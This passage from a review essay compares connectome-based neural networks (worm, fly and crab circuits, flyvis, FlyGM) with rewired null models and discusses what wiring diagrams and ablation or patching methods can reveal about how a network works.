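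On HalfCheetah and handwritten digits, the exact circuit did far worse than a dense network and soon stopped improving. The retrained tap-withdrawal circuit had outperformed standard networks on HalfCheetah, but those networks were tiny and trained by random search. Whether worm wiring appears to help can therefore depend on which circuit is tested and the network it is compared with.

Before the main training, an evolutionary search set each network's initial weights. The network with the worm's statistics started the main training with a score of about 22, while the other two started near zero. Its higher final score may therefore come partly from its initial weights.

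### Shuffling connections and strengths separately

The worm's connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses each connection has. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, shuffled the two separately. They used the worm's 297 neurons and 3,604 chemical connections as a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal weights stay fixed while a simple readout is trained on its activity. Because training cannot change a reservoir's wiring, the effects of the wiring should be easier to see.

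They measured how well the reservoir retained past inputs, computed nonlinear functions of them and kept different input histories apart. They repeated each measurement with 96 combinations of settings, such as the strength of the input and of the feedback. The shuffled networks performed better on average, but their performance depended more on the settings. The table gives this sensitivity as the standard deviation across the settings divided by the mean, so a lower value means steadier performance.

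| Ability | Worm network | Connections shuffled | Strengths shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering inputs | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Computing nonlinear functions | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Keeping input histories apart | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Either shuffle alone had about as much effect as both together, so the worm network's steadiness seems to depend on which connections are strong as well as which neurons connect. When Churchland and colleagues set every connection's strength to 1 or −1, shuffling instead made the networks steadier but worse.

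A simpler possible cause is the way the weights are scaled. Before testing a reservoir, researchers usually scale all its weights to give it a chosen spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the feedback amplifies activity. If the target is 1 and the original network has a spectral radius of 20, its weights shrink to a twentieth of their size. If shuffling lowers the radius to 10, the weights shrink only to a tenth and end up twice as large as those of the original. Shuffling the worm's real connection strengths did lower the radius, so the shuffled networks ran with larger weights. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from that of the wiring itself.

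The worm network was also partly artificial. Only 1,740 of its 3,604 connections had predicted signs (excitatory or inhibitory), and the rest were assigned signs at random in the same proportions. The neurons in the worm's throat are also disconnected from the others in the original network, but shuffling connects them.

### An advantage that vanished in the fly's visual system

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) first compared Flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system, with a naive random graph of the same size. Both networks started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring, which may have given Flyvis an advantage. They were then trained to detect which way an edge was moving. After five training steps, Flyvis had a lower error and much less neural activity than the random graph.

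Dhiman repeated the comparison with shared random starting parameters, and then with degree-preserving graphs instead of naive ones. The table gives the rewired network's value minus the connectome's, so a positive number means the connectome did better.

| Starting parameters | Null model | Error, 5 steps | Error, 10 steps | Activity, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Naive random | 0.184 | 0.058 | 1.206 |
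| Shared random | Naive random | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Shared random | Degree-preserving | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.011 |

Dhiman says the degree-preserving graphs removed the advantage in activity, but the shared starting point had already removed about 97% of it. Most of the apparent benefit of the fly's wiring therefore came from training on that wiring beforehand.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the wiring makes no difference to a fully trained network. Ten steps are hardly any training. The networks had to predict the direction of motion as two coordinates, and if the error is an average over the two, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would score 0.5. The connectome and the degree-preserving graphs scored about 0.52 after five steps from the shared start, so on this reading neither had learned anything yet. (Dhiman's formula can also be read as a sum, in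 which case the same answer would score 1.)

The rewired graphs also stayed close to the original. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each, and every swap changes two connections, so about two thirds of the fly's 1.5 million connections were unchanged. Churchland and colleagues' shuffled worm networks kept only 5% of the worm's original connections.

### Better scores from longer connections

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) trained networks for much longer and took distance into account. It used the wiring of a female fly's whole brain. A model of the eye turned pictures into the activity of 8,000 light-sensing neurons, and signals travelled through the network for three steps. The average activity of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells determined the answer. Training adjusted one factor for each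 connection. This factor could weaken the connection or reverse its sign, but could not make it stronger than its synapse count allowed.

The researchers compared the fly's wiring with four randomised versions, using the distance between cell bodies to estimate the length of each connection.

| Version | What changes | Connection lengths | Accuracy compared with the fly's wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
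| Unconstrained | Each neuron's targets | Much longer in total and on average | Higher |
| Pruned | As above, then connections removed | Same total, longer on average | Higher |
| Shuffled by distance | Which neurons connect | Same total and same distribution | Slightly lower |
| Shuffled within each neuron | Only the number of synapses per connection | Roughly the same for each neuron | Slightly lower |

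All the networks could distinguish blue circles from yellow ones, and the one with the fly's wiring did so with 92% accuracy before its connections were trained. The networks differed in accuracy on harder tasks. The network with the fly's wiring distinguished circles from stars correctly 64% of the time, and the unconstrained version 70%. The ranking was similar when the task was to identify which colour had more dots.

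Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate among networks with the same total wiring length, but their own pruned network has that length and scores higher. The fly's wiring outscores only the networks that also match its mixture of short and long connections. One of these, the version shuffled within each neuron, has the same connections as the fly, so its lower score is evidence about synapse counts rather than about which neurons are connected.

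Long connections probably helped so much because the signals had only three steps to cross the brain. In the two versions with extra long connections, nearly every neuron was active by the second step. Long connections might help less in a model that gave signals more steps. The researchers made only one graph of each kind, so the small gap between the fly's wiring and the network shuffled by distance could be a peculiarity of that one shuffled graph. Shuffling by distance also changes how many partners each neuron has.

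### Walking, where the fly's wiring did well

Besides Cho and colleagues' result, the strongest result in favor of the connectome comes from a task that real flies perform. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the mapped wiring of the fly's brain to move the legs of a simulated fly. Their controller, FlyGM, keeps the map's synapse counts and predicted signs fixed. Training sets a description of each neuron's properties, a shared rule for updating the neurons' activity, an encoder and a readout. The network first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already control walking, then improved by trial and error.

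Jin and colleagues trained a degree-preserving rewiring, a naive random graph and an ordinary feed-forward network in the same way. The table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
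| Naive random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Feed-forward network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The choice of null model affects how important the fly's wiring appears. In the sharp turn, the naive graph failed completely, and anyone who tested only that graph would have concluded that the fly's wiring was indispensable. The degree-preserving graph, which keeps each neuron's number of partners, closed most of the gap, but the fly's wiring still performed clearly better in every condition.

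The comparison was partly uneven because FlyGM used real synapse counts as connection strengths, while every connection in the rewired graphs had the same strength. This difference cannot fully explain FlyGM's better performance, since a version without the synapse counts also beat all the other networks.

The loops in the fly's wiring may be responsible. Neurons in FlyGM do not carry their own activity from one step to the next, so the network can retain information about the recent past only if signals circulate. Random swaps break up most two-way connections, so it would also be useful to run the kind of test that Cho and colleagues propose, which uses a rewired network with as many two-way connections as the fly has.

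### Why the verdicts differ

Comparing the real wiring with a rewired null model is fair only if the rest of the experiment treats both equally. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines how often experiments fail to do this. Modellers often adjust the settings that a connectome leaves out, such as how excitable neurons are, until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the rewired one. This favours the real wiring even if the two are equally good.

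Liu derives the size of this bias for a simple case in which both wirings have the same average score and the modeller keeps only the settings where the real wiring's score passes some threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the real wiring's false advantage is:

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ increases as fewer settings pass. If σ is 10 percentage points and ρ is 0.5, the real wiring appears to score 4 points higher when half the settings pass (λ = 0.8) and almost 9 points higher when only a tenth pass (λ = 1.75). Minnick and colleagues' untrained fly model could have this problem because they gave their shuffled networks the synapse strength that Shiu and colleagues had chosen for the real wiring.

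Starting parameters cause the same kind of bias in trained networks. Liu mirrored the wiring in flyvis. The mirrored network has the same structure as the original and can do almost as well with suitable parameters. But when Liu gave it the original's parameters, it did worse than a version with spatially shuffled connections in all 50 trained models. This misleading ranking remained after ten times as much retraining. Even after fifty times as much, the ranking depended on which trained model Liu had started from.

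Liu then tested claims about the fly's mushroom body, using a model that learns which odours predict reward or punishment. In the first comparison, every wiring used the settings tuned for the real one. In the second, Liu tuned each wiring separately. The third did the same, but only with settings that agree with measurements from living flies. The table gives the real wiring's lead in accuracy, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

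| Feature of the real wiring | Settings tuned for the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The separate dopamine neurons helped under every method. The advantage of the Kenyon cells' connections depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Tuning favoured a low share, but recordings suggest about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Liu sensibly attributes this failure to a fault in the model. Shuffling the connections that bring odour signals to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99% of the settings. So even within one brain region, whether the wiring matters depends on which connections are shuffled.

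Unequal settings explain Dhiman's original result, but not the advantages that Cho's and Jin's groups found, because both groups trained each wiring separately. Their experiments also differ from Dhiman's in how much the networks were trained and how thoroughly they were rewired. Dhiman's test would have missed a gap that appears only after long training and only when nearly all the connections have been moved.

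The task matters as well. The worm's crawling circuit helped a swimmer but hindered image recognition, and the fly's brain helped a simulated fly to walk. The fly's wiring also helped with addition, so the task does not always have to match what the animal does. Addition and walking both require a network to hold information over many steps, which loops make easier. In contrast, Pircher and colleagues' networks received the same image at every step, and Correig-Fraga and colleagues' had only three steps in which to use a loop. The wiring may therefore help when a task requires holding information over many steps, but this is only a guess from a few experiments that differ in many other ways.

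### Readable networks without an animal's wiring

None of these experiments measured whether people can understand the real wiring more easily than a shuffled version, though researchers could apply the interpretability scores for driving networks to both. The results are still relevant to what a designer of readable networks has to copy. In the worm studies, general properties such as sparsity, clustering and the balance of excitation and inhibition could account for most of the benefit. The driving networks with electrical synapses support this, since they benefited from sparse layers even though none of their connections were copied from a worm.

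If such properties are what matter, an engineer can choose connections that make the network easier to understand, for example by giving each sensor a short route to the output, keeping loops to a minimum and connecting each unit to only a few others. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models got their connections entirely from training and had small circuits that people could follow.

The features that make a connectome perform well could also make it harder to interpret. If two-way connections give the fly connectome its advantage in addition and walking, a network that copies them will have many pairs of neurons that influence each other, and it will be difficult to tell what each neuron contributes. An engineer might reasonably give up some accuracy for a network with fewer loops.

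Copying an animal's wiring has a benefit that performance scores do not measure. When a network's parameters and task stay close to the animal's, biologists' experiments can help explain how the network works, as recordings from T4 neurons did for flyvis. A network with shuffled wiring might detect motion just as well, but nobody could check how it worked against experiments on flies.

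## Does a known wiring diagram settle how a network works?

Experiments on an animal can help explain a network copied from it, but only as far as biologists understand the animal. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot fully explain its behaviour. In *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have not fully resolved how the worm's sensing and movement mechanisms work together across the network, or which interactions between neurons lead to movement.

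Biologists have not explained how the worm's nervous system works, although it has only 302 neurons and its wiring is known. A dedicated map of a small network is therefore not enough to explain it. The wiring can still help a great deal. For example, the connections of the worm's touch cells accounted for the direction of its escape. Whether the worm is also evidence against explaining artificial networks this way depends on what biologists still lack once they have the map.

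### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts the spread of signals in a living worm. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron in the head for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded how the others responded. The worms were awake but immobilised. The researchers recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

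They called a pair functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met this strict standard, and many others were too variable to classify. A large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse counted as functionally unconnected. The functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart on the map. The response of a single pair could also differ between trials and animals in size, timing and sometimes sign.

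Synapse counts alone aren't a fair basis for predicting responses, because signals also take indirect routes. The researchers therefore simulated the whole network, using the mapped connections, signs estimated from gene expression and common assumptions about timing, and stimulated the same neurons in the simulation. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in the worm, but agreement across all pairs was poor. The R² was below 0, which means the simulation's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

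They then chose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, while still allowing only connections on the map. The agreement improved but remained poor. Signals that travel outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. In 18 mutant worms that cannot release peptides and monoamines normally, the responses agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants.

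The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second instead of the usual 0.15, so signals may spread differently in healthy worms. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain some of the disagreement. But even without the simulation, it is clear that RID affects neurons it barely connects to and that many directly connected pairs did not respond.

### Different settings, same behaviour

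A much smaller circuit in crabs shows that biologists cannot work out the missing connection strengths and neuron properties from behaviour alone. This circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a few kinds of neuron in the crab's stomach system fire bursts in a fixed order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) models the circuit with three cells and seven inhibitory synapses.

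Even so, the circuit's settings vary widely between animals. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter for the rhythm vary two- to sixfold, and concludes that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes model circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing, although seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022), this happens because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, so many combinations of parameters produce the same output.

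A chain of three units is enough to produce the effect. The input *x* drives a middle unit with activity *m* = *ax*, which drives an output *y* = *bm*. The table gives three versions with the same wiring and an input of 1.

| *a* | *b* | Middle unit | Output | Output after adding 1 to the middle unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| −2 | −3 | −2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The output is six times the input in every version, so no one can tell the versions apart from the input and output alone. In the second version, the middle unit's value falls when the input rises, so a description of its role in the first version would be wrong for the second. Directly changing the middle unit distinguishes all three versions at once.

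The same thing happens in crabs. Marder reports that all the animals cope well with large changes in conditions such as temperature, but that more extreme changes make their rhythms break down and reveal differences between the animals. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that single neurons with very different properties can also behave alike in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same change.

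### What a map and a few recordings can settle

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many further measurements are needed to determine what the wiring leaves open. They used pairs of artificial networks, each with a teacher and a student. The teacher represents an animal with a mapped nervous system. The student has the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as each neuron's gain (how steeply it responds to input) and bias (how easily it becomes active). They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

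*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network has to perform a specific task. But recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. Without the connectome, the student network could not predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons from the same recordings. These results held for several artificial teacher networks, including two based on real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks the adult's head direction.

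The number of neurons one has to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If the activity of a thousand neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, one can infer most of what the others are doing from a few well-chosen neurons. One can also use the theory to estimate which neurons to record first.

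Counting the unknowns suggests why the map helps so much. The worm has 279 connected neurons, with 77,562 possible connections between them. If we know which connections exist and how strong they are, we only need to find a gain and a bias for each neuron, or 558 numbers. Many of these may hardly matter, since only some single-neuron settings strongly affect a network's activity, as *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes in its summary of this theory.

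That paper also tried to separate the effects of exact wiring from those of looser statistics, using the fly larva's connectome without fitting anything. Randomised networks whose neurons had the same numbers and strengths of connections amplified signals about as much as the real one, but the exact wiring determined where the signals went. A wiring diagram is therefore a better guide to the routes signals take than to the overall level of activity.

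The theory assumes that the student has all the teacher's connections and the right equations. The worm atlas suggests that biologists cannot yet assume this for a real animal. Randi and colleagues had recordings from almost every neuron in the head and fitted the strengths and signs of the connections, but the fit was poor. Their model also leaves out RID's peptides, which more recordings cannot fix.

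### The reply: an artificial network has no missing measurements

The builder of an artificial network already has the information that biologists lack. The builder can also change one number, replay exactly the same input and then restore the original number, which no biologist can do with a worm. Kim and colleagues counted more than 50,000 ways to combine possible models of the worm's neurons, muscles and body, whereas an artificial network has one set of equations, which its builder wrote.

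This is a good reply, because peptides and the unknown signs and strengths of connections explain much of the trouble with the worm, and none of these affects a 19-neuron driving controller. The worm's history is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand such a controller. But the reply shows only that the builder has all the data, and people can have all the data about a network and still fail to predict what it does.

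Minnick and colleagues had access to every number in the simulated fly network of *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Before testing how it responds to tastes, they predicted in writing that bitter signals would not suppress the neuron that extends the mouthparts, because the shortest routes from the bitter-sensing cells to that neuron are mostly excitatory. When they ran the network, bitter signals did suppress the neuron, so reading the wiring had led them to the wrong prediction.

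Testing single parts of the same network can also mislead. To find out why so many of its Kenyon cells (68%) responded to an odour, the researchers silenced 11 suspected types of excitatory neuron, one type at a time. Silencing one type reduced the share to 50%, but silencing any one of the other ten left it between 66% and 68%. Silencing all 11 together left only 3% of the Kenyon cells active, although adding up the separate effects predicts 40%. The types can evidently compensate for one another, so most of them look unimportant until several are silenced. *ApproxBrain* (2026) notes that automated searches for circuits in artificial networks have the same problem.

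### FlyHack: changing every connection in a model of fly vision

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) made fuller use of the access that the reply relies on than anyone had made with the driving networks. It studied flyvis, a network that exists in 50 trained copies. All the synapses from one cell type to another share one trained strength, so Dhawan treated them as a single connection. This gives 604 connections, few enough to change each one in turn.

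In ten copies, Dhawan showed the model a moving striped pattern and recorded *M*, how much motion the decoder reported in the correct direction. After changing connection *j*, Dhawan recorded the new value *M*ⱼ and calculated:

effect of *j* = (*M* − *M*ⱼ) / *M*

If replacing a connection's normal signal reduces the reported motion from 10 to 7, the connection's effect is 0.3. The experimenter must first choose what to replace the signal with, and Dhawan compared four options.

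| Replacement | What happens to the signal |
|---|---|
| Zero | The connection carries nothing at all |
| Average over other videos | A typical amount of current remains, without information about the test video |
| Signal recorded during a different behaviour | The connection carries information that belongs to another video |
| Average over the test video itself | Changes over time disappear, but some information about the test video remains |

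The choice of replacement made a large difference to which connections seemed most important. For each of the first three replacements, Dhawan listed the 20 connections with the largest effects. On average, only 6.6 connections appeared on all three lists. Random variation cannot explain this, because Dhawan ran every test three times and got the same top 20 each time. The lists differ because each replacement tests something different. A connection that supplies a steady current may have a large effect when cut but almost none when its signal is replaced with the average.

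Changing connections one by one takes too long in a large network, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. A common method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how each change would affect the output. Dhawan compared these estimates with the measured effects. The rank correlation was 0.87 when the estimates were calculated with the same replacement as the experiment (the average over other videos), but only 0.13 when they were calculated with a replacement of zero. The mismatched estimates still ranked most of the important connections near the top, so they could be used to find candidates, but not to measure how much each one matters. Even with the matching replacement, only about 13 of the true top 20 connections appeared in the estimated top 20.

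Dhawan then looked for a small set of connections that would be enough with every other connection set to zero. A set passed if the model's output still gave roughly the right direction and speed in at least six of eight test clips. A step-by-step search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten copies. When Dhawan instead added connections in order of their measured effects, passing typically required 320 of the 604.

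With the fourth replacement, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases and found circuits with a median of only 4.5 connections. But only three of these circuits contained any path from the model's light-sensing cells to the decoder, so the other 13 could not have detected anything. The averages came from the same video that the model received, so they supplied the answer despite the missing connections. Someone who saw only the small diagrams and high scores would have thought these networks were very easy to interpret.

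How small the mechanism looks also depends on whether one counts cell types or connections. Dhawan looked at the T4 and T5 cells, which detect motion, and searched for sets of cell types that let at least six of their eight subtypes keep their preference for one direction. The search succeeded in six of the ten copies, after adding between 4 and 9 types to a basic set of 21. The added types brought 71 to 164 connections, and Dhawan could then remove most of those, leaving 13 to 31. The criterion was lenient because it ignored how strongly the cells responded. When Dhawan required responses between half and twice the normal strength, only two of the six sets of cell types passed.

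Finally, Dhawan ran several tests on all 50 copies.

| Result | Copies out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Silencing T4 and T5 left at most two of the eight clips correct | 40 |
| Silencing T4 and T5 left at least six clips correct | 2 |
| The known motion pathway alone preserved direction preferences | 4 |
| A search with up to 15 added cell types preserved them | 25 |

Most copies depended heavily on T4 and T5, but two hardly did. The test may somewhat overstate these cells' importance to the computation, because silencing them also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. All 25 successful sets included the cell type Mi1, but only 17 included Mi4, and their other members varied. Dhawan found no sign that the unusual copies were bad at the task, although the only performance score published with the models has an uncertain origin.

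Some of the variation may come from the search, which adds or removes one part at a time and keeps the best result. In 455 of the 615 steps for pruning connections, several choices were too close to separate. Different choices might have led to a different small circuit in the same copy. The experiments cover only one model, but they are still strong evidence against the idea that known wiring and full access lead to a single explanation.

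The differences between copies matter less to an engineer than to a biologist. The engineer has to explain only the copy that drives the car and can measure it directly, although the explanation may not hold after retraining. The biologist wants to know which copy works like the fly, and measuring the copies cannot settle that. In the 50 copies, 190 of the 400 preferred directions of T4 and T5 cells were within 45 degrees of those in living flies, compared with 100 expected by chance.

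### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

In 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a simulated fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton and Abe presented a simulated fly two weeks later that walked under the control of a network based on a worm's connectome. They called it a digital sphinx, after the creature with the head of one species and the body of another. "We need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work," Brunton told The Transmitter.

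The walking was realistic, but it was not evidence about how a fly controls its legs, because the network contained no fly neurons. It was also not evidence about the worm, which has no legs and therefore no group of neurons for moving six of them in turn. Training had to supply the link between the activity of worm neurons and the fly's joints, and the simulated body limited which movements were possible.

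A trained readout can produce a chosen movement from many different sets of signals. Suppose a network produces 300 signals, none of which is a mixture of the others, and the readout multiplies each by a weight and adds them up to set the angle of one joint. Matching a chosen movement at 300 moments means solving 300 equations for 300 unknown weights. A solution exists for any such signals, whichever animal the wiring came from. Controlling a body is harder because each movement changes what the network senses next, but a flexible readout has the same kind of freedom to fit its weights to the task.

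The sphinx therefore also weakens what one can conclude from a fly that walks with a fly's connectome. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. If a trained system walks well with either the right connectome or a badly wrong one, good walking is no evidence that the right connectome works as it does in the animal. Kyllmann and Keesey make a related point about simulations, that a model built from a connectome is a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, not of the living brain.

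The connectome can still contribute. Jin and colleagues' comparison with rewired networks is evidence that the fly's wiring helped, although the fly's walking alone is not. Success is also more informative when the link between network and body is fixed, as with Minnick and colleagues' hand-written rules. When they replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2% of the odour sources, compared with 95% normally, so a good walking pattern alone could not explain its success.

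*FlyHack* contains a similar warning about illusions. When a moving pattern swaps light and dark at every step, flies respond as if it were moving backward. At one pattern size and speed, 37 of the 50 flyvis copies did the same, but so did all ten small and medium-sized image networks trained on the same task without fly wiring, so this illusion did not distinguish fly wiring from other designs. Flies also turn in response to certain motionless patterns of light and shade. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 copies of flyvis would reproduce this, but none did so consistently, and neither did the ordinary image networks.

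### What a claim about a unit's role has to specify

Dhawan concludes that a claim about a mechanism should state which model family, intervention, division of the network into parts and trained copy it applies to. The same experiments suggest that it should also state the inputs, the behaviour and the effect size, because circuits whose responses were far too strong or too weak still met a loose criterion.

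The 2020 driving network had an interneuron that became active in left turns. "This neuron controls left turns" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that "in the copy that drove on the track, replacing this neuron's activity with its average over a whole lap makes the predicted path at least 30% straighter in left bends, and changes it by less than 5% in right bends." The percentages are only examples. The average has to come from the whole lap because an average over left bends alone would still leak the information that the car was in a left bend, the same leak that produced Dhawan's tiny circuits. Setting the neuron's activity to zero would also be a legitimate test, but of a different claim.

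To make a claim about the design in general, the engineer would have to retrain the network several times and report how many copies contain a neuron with this effect. A claim that worm-like wiring produces such neurons would also require a comparison with rewired networks.

The claim should also cover what happens when other neurons are missing, because several neurons may share a job. This is easier to test in a small network than in flyvis. A 19-neuron network has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible combinations of silenced and active neurons, and a computer could run all of them on a short recording. The 64 cell types of flyvis have about 18 billion billion combinations, so researchers have to rely on searches that may miss the important ones.
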